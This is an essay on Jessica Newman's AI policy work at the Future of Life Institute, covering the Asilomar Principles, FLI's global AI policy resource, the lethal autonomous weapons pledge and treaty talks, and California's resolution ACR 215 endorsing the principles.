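# Jessica Newman's AI Policy Work at the Future of Life Institute

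## Newman's role at FLI and the Asilomar Principles

Jessica Newman is an AI policy researcher who worked for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) from late 2017 or earlier until at least December 2019. FLI is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI and nuclear weapons. In January 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced twenty-three principles for beneficial AI, and part of its policy work in the following years was persuading governments to support them. Newman built FLI's online guide to national AI strategies, testified for the institute in Sacramento, and wrote and spoke about how governments and companies should handle AI.

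Newman came to AI policy from a broader interest in new technologies and their social effects. According to *Jessica Cussins Newman*, an undated biography from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, she took a bachelor's degree in anthropology at UC Berkeley and a master's in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. In 2016–17 she was a student fellow in international and global affairs at Harvard's Belfer Center. She also held research posts at Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, at the Institute for the Future (a forecasting nonprofit) and at the Center for Genetics and Society, which studies the social side of human genetic technologies. By the time of the biography she had published 18 articles and more than 130 blog posts on emerging technologies. One outlet was *The Pharmaceutical Journal*, so she probably did not write only about AI.

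While at FLI, Newman was also a research fellow at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, where she worked on digital governance and the security implications of AI, and a research advisor to The Future Society, a think tank on the governance of emerging technologies. New America, a Washington think tank, lists the same three posts. The overlap makes it hard to tell what she did for FLI, because a paper or talk from these years may come from her Berkeley work instead.

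Sources also differ on her name. FLI's staff lists and newsletters call her Jessica Cussins, and the *FLI October 2019 Newsletter* (2019) still did so when it reported a talk she gave at Stanford. Stanford and New America use Jessica Cussins Newman. The OECD's undated page *Jessica Cussins* uses Jessica Cussins in its heading and Jessica Cussins Newman in its text. Jessica Newman is the later form.

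No source gives a start or end date for Newman's FLI post. The earliest dated trace of her work there is Cussins's *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, published on 14 November 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists her in the core team and the article as the year's second most-read on FLI's website. She is not among the organisers and attendees named in Ariel Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), FLI's record of the Asilomar conference. Her Harvard fellowship covered the 2016–17 academic year, so she probably started at FLI in the second half of 2017, but this is a guess.

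It is even less clear when Newman's role at FLI ended. In *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team*, a podcast FLI released on 28 December 2019, she described herself as "an AI policy specialist with the Future of Life Institute". The only later sources are undated biographies. The *Jessica Cussins* page lists her as leading Berkeley's AI Security Initiative and still working for FLI, but it is impossible to tell whether she held the FLI post when the page went up or someone had carried over an old sentence.

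FLI called Newman both "AI Policy Specialist" and "AI Policy Lead". The second title seems to overstate her position, at least at the end of 2019, because Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, said in the December podcast that he was heading the institute's overall AI policy effort. Jared Brown handled government affairs, and Emilia Javorsky worked on autonomous weapons.

### What "AI policy" means

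In August 2018, Conn interviewed Newman and Allan Dafoe, then director of the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* podcast. Conn asked them how AI policy differs from AI governance. Newman saw no firm boundary, but she thought of policy as "a little bit more operational, a little bit more finite", and of governance as a broader term that includes industry norms and principles as well as government action. Dafoe added that companies and governments develop policies deliberately, whereas governance also includes things nobody designed, such as public opinion and the unspoken norms of a profession.

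AI policy consists of deliberate measures on AI by governments or organisations, such as strategies, funding rules and laws. AI governance is the wider set of norms, institutions, company practices and laws that shape how people develop and use AI. For example, if researchers at several laboratories habitually hold back results they consider dangerous, that habit is a form of governance. If one of the laboratories then writes the habit into its publication rules, it has made a policy.

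The distinction between soft law and binding law matters more for judging what FLI achieved. Soft law consists of principles, pledges and guidelines that no court or regulator enforces, while binding law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that create legal duties. Newman's example of regulation on the podcast was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which is binding, so a company that breaks it can be fined. The Asilomar AI Principles are soft law, and a laboratory that signs them and then ignores them risks some embarrassment. Soft law is attractive because people will agree to it quickly, including people who would fight a statute with the same wording, but it doesn't require them to do anything.

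### FLI in 2018

The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* shows a core team of six, including Newman, and spending of about $3 million, most of it on research grants. The main item was a new round of grants for work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. Elon Musk donated the $2 million for that round. 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million, and ten received funding.

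Most of the ten projects were technical, but a couple dealt with governance. Dafoe's programme received $276,000, tied for the largest grant. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make competitors in an AI race comply with safety agreements. In such a race, companies or states give up safety or other values to gain a lead.

FLI's accounts did not list policy work separately. The institute divided its spending among research, outreach and education, conferences, nuclear projects and project support. The outreach money went mainly to the website and to helping scientists and industry leaders call for UN negotiations on a ban on autonomous weapons. The lack of a separate entry is little guide to how much the policy work mattered, since testimony and a web page cost hardly anything beyond someone's time. It does mean that in 2018 a few people, rather than a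 department, did this work alongside the institute's other projects. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president, described preparing a conference on AGI in Puerto Rico as the institute's largest undertaking of the year.

### Newman's activities in 2018

The institute's year-end review in *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2019) has the fullest list of what Newman did. It gives dates, events and hosts, but almost nothing about what she contributed.

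On 10 February she took part in the one-day Global Governance of AI Roundtable in Dubai, part of that year's World Government Summit. The meeting was held under the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI and had almost 100 participants from more than 20 countries. Its organisers wanted policy recommendations and a roadmap that countries around the world could eventually adopt, according to The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018). Participants also debated the use of AI in transport, healthcare, energy, finance and the law. The Future Society, a think tank that Newman advised, helped to organise the meeting, but her biographies do not show whether she was advising it by then. Kumar lists her among FLI's people and describes her only as a participant.

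Newman's most sustained commitment was to the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies, universities and nonprofits to work out good practice. She participated in its working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI in May, August and November. Her FLI colleague Richard Mallah joined the groups on safety-critical AI and on labour and the economy. Newman's group was the closest to present-day harms, while FLI was better known for its concern about superintelligence.

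Much of the rest was attendance. In May she went to the Cognitive Revolution Symposium in San Francisco, which a Geneva security-policy centre, an ethics laboratory at ETH Zurich and the Swiss science network swissnex put on together, as Kumar (2018), in *FLI May, 2018 Newsletter*, reported at the time. June was crowded:

- a strategy meeting on coordination between the great powers over AI, which the Foresight Institute held in San Francisco
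- a US–China summit on AI technology in Half Moon Bay
- a workshop on AI and human decision-making in Palo Alto
- the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco

The review says she spoke on three occasions. She gave a talk on preventing lethal autonomous weapons to a delegation of European policymakers in March, testified for FLI before a state senate committee in Sacramento in August, and sat on an AI panel at a Foresight Institute event in December. The review also credits her with publishing FLI's global AI policy resource. An entry that says "participated in" could mean anything from drafting a text to sitting in the audience. Of the work listed, readers can still examine only the policy resource and the testimony to see what she did.

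Newman's own contribution is harder to identify in the following year. In the December 2019 podcast she listed comments to the European Commission's expert group on AI, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board and the US standards agency NIST, as well as a briefing at the California legislature and a meeting with the White House science office. She said "we" throughout, so the drafting could have been hers, Brown's or somebody else's. Her share of FLI's work on an AI task force at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is also unclear. Conn had joined the task force by May 2018, and the OECD's page lists Newman as a member at some later date.

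### How FLI drafted the Asilomar Principles

The Asilomar Principles predate Newman's first dated work for FLI, and nothing connects her with the drafting. The conference that produced them had 146 attendees and ran for two and a half days, after a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants. Most speakers were AI researchers, with some economists, philosophers and industry leaders. The last morning covered law, policy and ethics, with a panel that included people from Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union, a UN crime-research institute and a US intelligence research agency.

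*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) developed the principles. Staff first compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI from existing reports on its promise and dangers, then looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. Before the meeting, they surveyed attendees for corrections and additions and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and gave detailed comments, which led to several new principles, better wording for others, and in some cases competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all the attendees how strongly they supported each version. The final list contained 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

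If all 146 people answered, a principle needed the support of a little over 130 of them to reach 90%, and about fifteen dissenters could block it. That threshold favours principles that people can accept for different reasons. For example, two researchers with very different concerns agreed with the "capability caution" principle, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was bothered by what he took to be a hint that superhuman AI was coming soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued that one should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

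Tegmark nonetheless wrote in the report for 2017 that the principles had "real teeth", because they mention superintelligence, existential risk and AI that improves itself, whereas an earlier FLI open letter had been vague. His description is fair as to the topics, but the principles are not legally enforceable. It was unusual for well-known AI researchers to sign a statement that used these terms, and 1,273 of them had done so by the end of 2017.

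### What the principles contain

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall into three groups. Five principles concern research goals, funding and culture. Thirteen concern ethics and values, including safety, privacy, responsibility and the alignment of AI systems with human values. The last five concern longer-term issues, such as catastrophic risk and superintelligence.

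Only some of them bear directly on policy:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 3, Science-Policy Link | "Constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers |
| 5, Race Avoidance | Cooperation between AI developers, so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
| 14, Shared Benefit | AI that benefits and empowers as many people as possible |
| 16, Human Control | Humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" |
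| 18, AI Arms Race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |

Principle 3 more or less describes Newman's job. Principle 16 is close to her 2019 podcast argument that society should keep human control over automated decisions and decide collectively where to use them. Principles 5 and 18 both concern races, but Principle 5 applies to teams building any kind of AI, while Principle 18 covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Its entire text is that an arms race in them "should be avoided".

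That wording does not mention a ban, and a government could accept it while arguing that export controls, or a lead so large that rivals give up, would avoid a race just as well. FLI campaigned for an international ban, so it was asking for more than the attendees had endorsed at Asilomar. The principle on self-improving AI is even less specific. Such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", but the principle does not specify who would set or check the measures, or what would happen to a developer who refused.

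## The Global AI Policy Resource

The Asilomar Principles did not specify who should act on them, and in 2018 most governments had only begun to decide what they wanted to do about AI. Newman's Global AI Policy Resource, a set of pages on FLI's website, described what governments had announced and what experts were recommending. Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, credits her with compiling it, so she almost certainly did most of the work.

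### What the resource contained

Newman described the resource on the Future of Life Institute's August 2018 podcast. At that point it had three parts:

- a map of AI strategies, covering 27 countries and 6 international initiatives
- a list of 14 policy challenges, such as technological unemployment, surveillance and privacy, and computational propaganda (the use of software to spread political messages), each linked to relevant principles and recommendations
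- reading lists in seven categories, with dozens of papers, reports and articles on subjects ranging from overviews of AI policy to existential risk

An official drafting a ministry's position on facial recognition could look under the surveillance heading to see what people in the field had proposed, check the map for what other governments had announced, and use the reading lists for background. Most of the documents were already public, so the benefit was the time saved in finding them.

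Newman said she and her colleagues updated the resource regularly, and she called it "more of an empirical exercise" than a set of proposals. She also said most countries had strategies and frameworks but no concrete policies yet, which means the map mainly showed intentions.

She hoped that the map would encourage transparency and collaboration. It helped with transparency because anyone could compare what governments had promised. It could also help a ministry find its counterparts abroad, but it didn't give the ministry a reason to work with them, and many of the strategies were about getting ahead of other countries. China's plan of July 2017, for example, set the goal of becoming the world's primary centre for AI innovation by 2030.

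There is little evidence of who used the resource. Dafoe, Newman's fellow guest on the podcast, recommended it to listeners and said it linked to most of the key readings. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, ailab.world's independent list of country plans, includes FLI's page among its useful references. Neither the recommendation nor the listing shows that a government relied on the resource.

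### The United States and France

Newman's main example on the podcast was the contrast between the United States and France. President Trump had just signed the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act, which set up a 15-member national security commission on AI. The Pentagon was also opening a Joint AI Center, which would look at an ethical framework for defence uses of AI. Newman saw these steps as the beginnings of a national strategy, but one built around defence. She said Trump's priority for consumer uses of AI was to remove regulatory barriers and leave development to companies.

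France had published a national strategy, *AI for Humanity*, along with a long report that dealt with ecology, sustainability and transparency as well as industry. According to Newman, the French wanted the state to lead and were pushing back against companies' control of data. They had spent a year on the strategy and held hundreds of interviews, including with members of the public. She thought other governments could learn from this, because people are more likely to support a policy they were consulted on.

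The contrast is broadly right, but a longer account of the same two countries makes it less sharp. In *An Overview of National AI Strategies*, Dutton (2018) reported that the White House had announced four goals for AI in May, which were to remove barriers to innovation, keep American leadership, support workers and promote public research. The Obama administration had also published three reports on AI, on subjects including ethics, fairness and automation.

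In France, a mission led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote a long report that recommended concentrating on healthcare, transport, the environment and defence. President Macron's own plan drew heavily on the report, but Dutton pointed out that Macron did not mention that recommendation and spoke only of healthcare and transport. The ecological side that Newman picked out was therefore probably stronger in the report than in the government's commitments. Macron also promised public money for start-ups and industrial projects, and rules that would help French "AI champions" to grow.

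Newman was also comparing a finished strategy with a handful of separate American measures. Users of the map would have needed to know this, because a coloured country looks much the same whether its government has a budget and a plan or only a new committee.

### Newman's shorter examples

Estonia was working on an AI law so that companies would know the rules before they started work there. The Estonians expected clear rules to encourage innovation, and Newman thought the case would be important to watch. She was more cautious about the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that the United Kingdom had set up, because the government had only opened a public consultation on it and begun looking for a chair in June. New York City had a task force studying where public services used algorithms and who was accountable for them, and she hoped other places would copy it.

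She also gave two international examples. Twenty-five European countries had signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, covering research and social, security and legal questions. The G7 had adopted the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of AI, which called for human-centric AI, public trust, lifelong learning, and support for women and underrepresented groups in AI development.

Only one of these five, Estonia's, was a plan for binding rules on companies. Newman said that the G7 statement was not regulatory. Her examples were therefore a fair sample of AI policy in 2018, when governments were mostly producing soft law and new advisory bodies.

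### Was it the most comprehensive?

In FLI's review of 2018, Kumar called Newman's work "the most comprehensive resource" for research publications, information on national strategies, and policy recommendations. Kumar did not name any of the several other resources for comparison.

The closest was an overview that the Canadian policy researcher Tim Dutton published online on 28 June 2018 with 15 entries. By 25 July he had expanded it to 26, including two for groups of countries (the European Commission and the Nordic-Baltic region). He asked readers to comment if he had missed a country or made a mistake. Newman's map covered slightly more places a few weeks later, but Dutton gave most countries several paragraphs, with budgets, dates and the people behind each plan. In his entry on Mexico, for instance, he explains that the British embassy commissioned the country's strategy paper and a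 British government fund paid for it.

Dutton then wrote a stricter survey, *Building an AI World* (2018), for CIFAR, the research organisation that leads Canada's AI strategy. It counted only 18 strategies as of November. The number is lower because Dutton defined a strategy as a set of coordinated government policies with the clear aim of maximising AI's benefits and minimising its costs. This ruled out the United States and Russia, which had AI policies but no overall plan. It also ruled out Brazil, whose digital strategy only touched on AI, and Nigeria, which had only announced a robotics and AI agency.

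By that definition, Newman's 27 countries can't all have had strategies in August. Ten more governments had announced that a strategy was coming, so her map probably included plans in preparation as well as countries like the United States. That was sensible for a guide, since policymakers would want it to cover the United States. But it makes the number a poor measure of comprehensiveness, because anyone can cover more countries by loosening the criteria for inclusion.

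The CIFAR study also compared the strategies' priorities, which would have taken a reader weeks to work out from the documents linked on a map. Dutton sorted the contents of each strategy into eight policy areas, including research, skills, ethics and government services, and estimated how much money and attention each area received relative to the rest of that strategy. He found that industrial use of AI was the top priority in eight of the 18 strategies and scientific research in seven. Inclusion and social well-being came last. Only five strategies touched on all eight areas.

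Other organisations were doing similar work. *In Pursuit of Autonomy* (Saran, Natarajan and Srikumar, 2018), written for the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, surveyed national strategies. The British innovation foundation Nesta launched a pilot with a searchable database, a map and a timeline. The pilot included regulations, technical standards and ethics guidelines as well as strategies, so it covered a wider range of official documents than Newman's map. However, Nesta's announcement is undated and may be later than FLI's claim.

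FLI's claim is plausible if it refers to the combination of a map of national strategies and a list of challenges with recommendations. Neither of Dutton's surveys had such a list, which was probably the most useful part for someone writing a policy. The claim is weak for national strategies alone, since Newman's map was a little broader than Dutton's overview but, judging from her description, much less detailed.

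Later counts of national AI strategies vary with the definitions used. *AI Policy and National Strategies* (2021), part of Stanford's annual AI Index report, found that just over 30 countries and regions had followed Canada in publishing a strategy by December 2020. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, put the number at 49 for the same date. They searched for strategies in all 205 states on their list and found 95 by the end of 2025.

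### What a list of strategies cannot show

A map of AI strategies can count a country as having a plan even if its government does nothing about it. Mexico and Italy would both have counted in the summer of 2018, when Dutton wrote about them. Both had published AI papers and changed governments, and he could not tell whether the new leaders would carry out the recommendations.

Readers could also underestimate a country's AI policy by looking only at its strategy. Canada's strategy was almost entirely about research and talent, but the country had policies on data and skills elsewhere. The United States is a more extreme case because it had no strategy. The Pentagon spent about $7.4 billion in 2017 on AI and supporting fields such as cloud computing, according to an estimate that Dutton cites, while France promised €1.5 billion over a five-year presidential term. The two figures are not strictly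 comparable, since the Pentagon's covers much more than AI, but the United States was clearly no less active than France.

To find out what governments did, researchers have to look beyond the strategies. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* compared the stated aims of national plans with conditions in each country. Those conditions supported the aims on research and data, but some governments said they wanted to use AI in public services without having the conditions that would make this likely. The analysts suspected that these governments had other motives. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) collected action plans and budget documents alongside each strategy. These are better evidence than the strategy alone, although budgets show planned spending, not actual spending.

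The French strategy is an example of what a follow-up can add. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on the strategy in its policy database. The entry, *National Strategy on AI* (2025), puts the budget of the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, at €1.85 billion, more than Macron had announced. The money helped create a network of research institutes, research chairs, doctoral programmes and a supercomputer called Jean Zay. OECD staff also ran a survey and interviews in 2024 for *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* to find out how far the 27 EU members had carried out their commitments, work that one person keeping a web page up to date could not have done.

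### Later versions

By December 2022, FLI had added a dashboard to the top of the page. In *Global AI Policy*, Yelizarova (2022) explains that FLI developed it with the consulting firm PwC. They downloaded documents from the OECD's database in February 2022, and PwC's language-processing software sorted them by topic. A reader could click on a country to see how many documents it had for each year and subject, or open individual documents.

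Software can sort far more documents than one researcher can read, but it doesn't pick out the important ones. The dashboard also had the same gaps as the OECD's collection, and Yelizarova warned that a country with no bubble on the map might still have AI documents. When the page came out, the data were ten months old.

Much of the introduction is the same as the description in the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2018. That report lists "three complementary resources"; in 2022 the number became four, and the dashboard came first. The introduction still lists a global landscape of AI strategies, but the page has only three sections: the dashboard, the challenges and the further resources. Most likely someone replaced Newman's map with the dashboard and forgot to correct the introduction.

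The list of challenges also shrank from 14 to ten. *AI Policy Challenges* (Davey, 2018) has the ten-item list and is dated 17 July 2018, but its present version must be later. Newman counted 14 challenges a month after that date, and the page refers to FLI's comments on the AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed only in 2022. The date may be when the first version went online. Tucker Davey was on FLI's core team in 2018 and could have worked on that version, but the page is not evidence of what Newman wrote. The list still includes work, surveillance and manipulation, the subjects she mentioned on the podcast.

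FLI had also stopped keeping its own reading lists by March 2023. *AI Policy Resources* (Jones, 2023) instead directs readers to databases that other organisations maintain, starting with the OECD's, which then contained more than 800 policy initiatives from 69 countries and territories.

### Databases in 2026

The OECD's Policy Navigator is now the nearest equivalent to Newman's map, with entries from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Governments supply much of the information. For example, a French official added the entry on France's strategy in July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it that December. This keeps the database current, but governments have an interest in describing their own policies favourably. The American entries include the AI Action Plan of 2025 and a 2019 executive order that set up a coordinated federal strategy. Less than a year before that order, Newman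 had described only the beginnings of such a strategy. The OECD defines policy initiatives loosely enough to also include Stargate, a data-centre project run by private companies.

Faveri and Bhasin made their count by going through the countries one by one, because they considered FLI's and the OECD's lists either out of date or based on a different definition of a strategy. Readers who need the text of the rules can use Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss nonprofit that publishes daily updates from official sources and has a tool for comparing versions of a law line by line. The University of Zurich's *AI Policy* has country-by-country comparisons, and its researchers updated the Australian entry in March 2026.

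The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has moved on to international agreements. In 2026 it launched *Global Governance of AI*, a hub where it rates international initiatives on whether they meet criteria in areas such as safety standards, red lines and benefit sharing. The hub does not list national strategies. FLI found no existing initiatives to rate for emergency response or compliance checking.

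## Advocacy to lawmakers on autonomous weapons and the Asilomar Principles

Newman's policy resource described what governments were doing about AI. In 2018 FLI was also pressing for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and urging California's legislature to endorse the Asilomar Principles. Newman had a small recorded part in the weapons campaign and a larger one in the California effort.

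### The weapons pledge

Newman's November 2017 article was about *Slaughterbots*, FLI's short film in which small drones hunt and kill people. Her March 2018 talk to European policymakers was about how to prevent such weapons, but Kumar does not record who they were or what she recommended. That September, the European Parliament passed a resolution supporting a ban. *Making a Difference*, FLI's annual report for 2018, credits the institute's influence on the resolution to its open letters, its pledge against autonomous weapons and Ariel Conn's work at the UN, rather than to Newman's talk.

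Newman's colleagues led the work on the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Max Tegmark announced it on 18 July 2018 at a large AI conference in Stockholm, and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, was another key organiser. Signatories agree that the choice to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine". They call on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Until then, they promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them.

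Conn (2018) explained in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that the pledge does not cover the military drones of the time, which people controlled, or systems that only defend against other weapons.

At launch, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge, including Google DeepMind, University College London, Elon Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Within six weeks, at a UN meeting in August 2018, FLI reported nearly 240 organisations and over 3,000 individuals. By the end of the year the totals were 244 and 3,187. In August 2026, the pledge had 5,218 signatures.

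The pledge is soft law, with no mechanism for checking whether signatories keep it. FLI told the UN that most AI researchers had no interest in building AI weapons, so the pledge was probably easy for most signatories to make. It could still make building such weapons disreputable, which was part of the aim.

That kind of pressure had already worked once, in 2018, when the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) was planning an AI weapons laboratory with a major arms company. Walsh led a boycott of the university with FLI's help, and more than 50 well-known researchers from 30 countries joined. In less than a week KAIST promised not to work on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". But a defence ministry, unlike a university, can manage without foreign research collaborators.

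### The arguments over a ban

FLI's moral argument is that if a weapon picks its own target and kills the wrong person, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame one of the others, and possibly nobody is culpable. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) adds that if the world allows an algorithm to decide whom to kill, it will be hard to insist on human responsibility for less drastic decisions, such as those in courts and hospitals.

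The security argument would matter even to a government that rejected the moral one. Conn presented it to the UN in August in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018). Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't require expensive materials that are hard to get. Once one major power developed them, others would follow, production would become cheap, and the weapons would reach the black market. Terrorists and dictators could then use them for assassinations or to kill members of a particular ethnic group. Jones also worried about accidental escalation, since two opposing systems could react to each other faster than a person could intervene.

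FLI disputes the view that autonomous weapons would make war more humane because they could be more precise than soldiers and would keep soldiers off the battlefield. It argues that precision does not require full autonomy, since AI can help a person identify targets accurately while the person still makes the decision. It also argues that a country may go to war more readily if it risks fewer of its own soldiers.

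The first reply is convincing as long as a person can stay in contact with the weapon. It is weaker when an enemy jams the signal, and Jones acknowledges that resistance to jamming is an advantage of fully autonomous systems. A military that expects jamming would give up that advantage under a rule requiring human control.

Others doubt that the threat is as serious as FLI believes. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, debated *Slaughterbots* with FLI in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He doubted that governments would mass-produce drones like those in the film, or that people would have no defence against them. FLI's security argument requires at least that governments mass-produce them.

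States developing the weapons have a simpler objection, which is that a ban would take away a military advantage. They would be even worse off if rivals secretly broke it. Jones thought a treaty should ideally have an enforcement mechanism, but pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention had done more good than harm without one. That precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme.

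### Google and Project Maven

Newman's best-documented remarks on military AI concern Google. On the Future of Life Institute's August 2018 podcast, Conn asked whether public distrust could stop the development of AI. Newman did not expect companies to stop, but she thought the public and employees could change what companies did. Her main example was Google, which had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees objected to the military use of their technology, and Newman said their protests led Google to publish ethical principles for AI, let the contract lapse and rule out work on autonomous weapons.

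Allan Dafoe, the other guest, said employees had this power because many AI researchers have political convictions as well as an interest in money, and are likely to change companies if they dislike how their work is used. Newman later mentioned that countries were competing for a small number of researchers. A company that loses such people cannot easily replace them.

In February 2025 Google removed the commitment on weapons from its principles. Hassabis and James Manyika announced the change on the company's blog, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Hassabis had signed FLI's pledge in 2018.

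Newman's point still holds after the reversal, since the employees did change Google's conduct in 2018, but the commitment lasted less than seven years. Google had written the rule itself and could delete it without breaking any law. The example now better supports Newman's other point on the podcast, that norms need monitoring and accountability, and the case for the binding treaty that FLI wanted.

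### Why there is no treaty

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a decision. These include the countries with advanced weapons programmes, which have the most to lose from a ban. More support for a ban therefore makes little difference unless it comes from the countries blocking it.

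In April 2018, 26 countries supported some type of ban, and the number later rose to 30. China was among them, but the United States and Russia were not. At the August meeting, Conn read FLI's statement and spoke at a side event at the invitation of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups. The meeting reached no conclusions. The following February, Tegmark wrote that the UN effort had "collapsed".

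By 2020 FLI no longer expected the CCW to produce a treaty. Jones wrote that the CCW could probably achieve only incremental progress, in part because new law required unanimity. FLI still thought a binding ban was the best outcome but was now willing to support weaker measures along the way, such as national laws, political declarations and agreements in other international forums.

The CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 had a similar result. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a clear majority backed a plan to finish a protocol by 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and over the rest of the week Russia and the United States weakened the text.

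On the last night, the majority gave up one phrase after another to keep the two countries on board. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three the majority had dropped them, and states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument without settling whether it would be binding.

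Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his account is partisan. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the same outcome, with two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she admitted that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal that year. Tegmark complained that states were content to discuss the issue "for the 14th year".

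Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Russia could not veto such a treaty, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaty.

### California's endorsement

FLI had a much easier time in California. During 2018 it worked with Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the State Assembly, on a resolution in support of the Asilomar Principles. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) has the dates and votes for the measure, Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215:

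| Date in 2018 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Kiley introduces the resolution | |
| 19 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it | 10–0 |
| 25 June | Assembly adopts it | no count listed |
| 14 August | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 5–0 |
| 30 August | Senate adopts it | 39–0 |

Seventy-two other legislators from both parties joined Kiley as sponsors, in an Assembly of 80 members. Few people seem to have found the resolution controversial. Digital Democracy's *ACR 215* (2018), a page on a site that tracks the California legislature, lists about an hour of discussion across the two committees and the two floor votes.

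Half of that hour was in the Senate Judiciary Committee, where Newman probably testified. FLI recorded only that she spoke on its behalf at a state senate committee hearing in Sacramento in August. This matches the Judiciary Committee's hearing on 14 August, the only Senate committee hearing on ACR 215. However, Digital Democracy's listing does not name the witnesses, and she could have been there for another bill. If she did testify on ACR 215, she may have helped explain the principles to the senators, but she is unlikely to have changed the result, because the Assembly had already adopted the resolution and nobody in either house had voted against it.

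In the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), published the day after the Senate vote, Newman said that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics" and to promote trust, security and the common good. She thought California's support would help establish shared values among policymakers, researchers and others, and she encouraged other governments to endorse the principles too.

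Kiley gave a rather different reason in the same press release, saying the resolution would help "to reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI and spread the benefits widely. Both could support the resolution because it did not require a choice between Newman's aim of slowing a race and Kiley's aim of keeping California ahead.

### Why ACR 215 is not a law

FLI acknowledged in its press release that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". But in early 2019 both Kumar's review of the year and the annual report incorrectly called ACR 215 a "new law".

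California's legislature can make law only by passing a bill, which goes to the governor to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution needs only both houses to agree. After the Senate vote, ACR 215 returned to the Assembly and then went to the secretary of state for filing, without going to the governor. Its official reference, "Res. Chapter 206, Statutes of 2018", looks like a citation to a law and may have caused the confusion.

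Neither the form nor the content of the California measure is binding. According to the legislative counsel's summary in the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), it "would express the support of the Legislature" for the principles as guiding values.

Legislative staff cited the resolution at least once, in 2025, when state senators considered a bill to stop companies from defending themselves in court by claiming that an AI system had caused harm autonomously. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, cites ACR 215 as background and repeats the Asilomar warning that the risks of AI could be catastrophic or existential. It also describes the principles as "aspirational rather than prescriptive". Staff could therefore point to the resolution as an official position when arguing for a binding rule. But AB 316 had its own sponsors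 and arguments, and it would probably have reached the committee without ACR 215.

### ACR 96 and SB 53

In June 2023 Assemblyman Josh Hoover proposed ACR 96, a resolution for the legislature to endorse the principles again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), called it "virtually identical" to ACR 215 and recommended it for the consent calendar, the list of measures that members expect to pass without debate.

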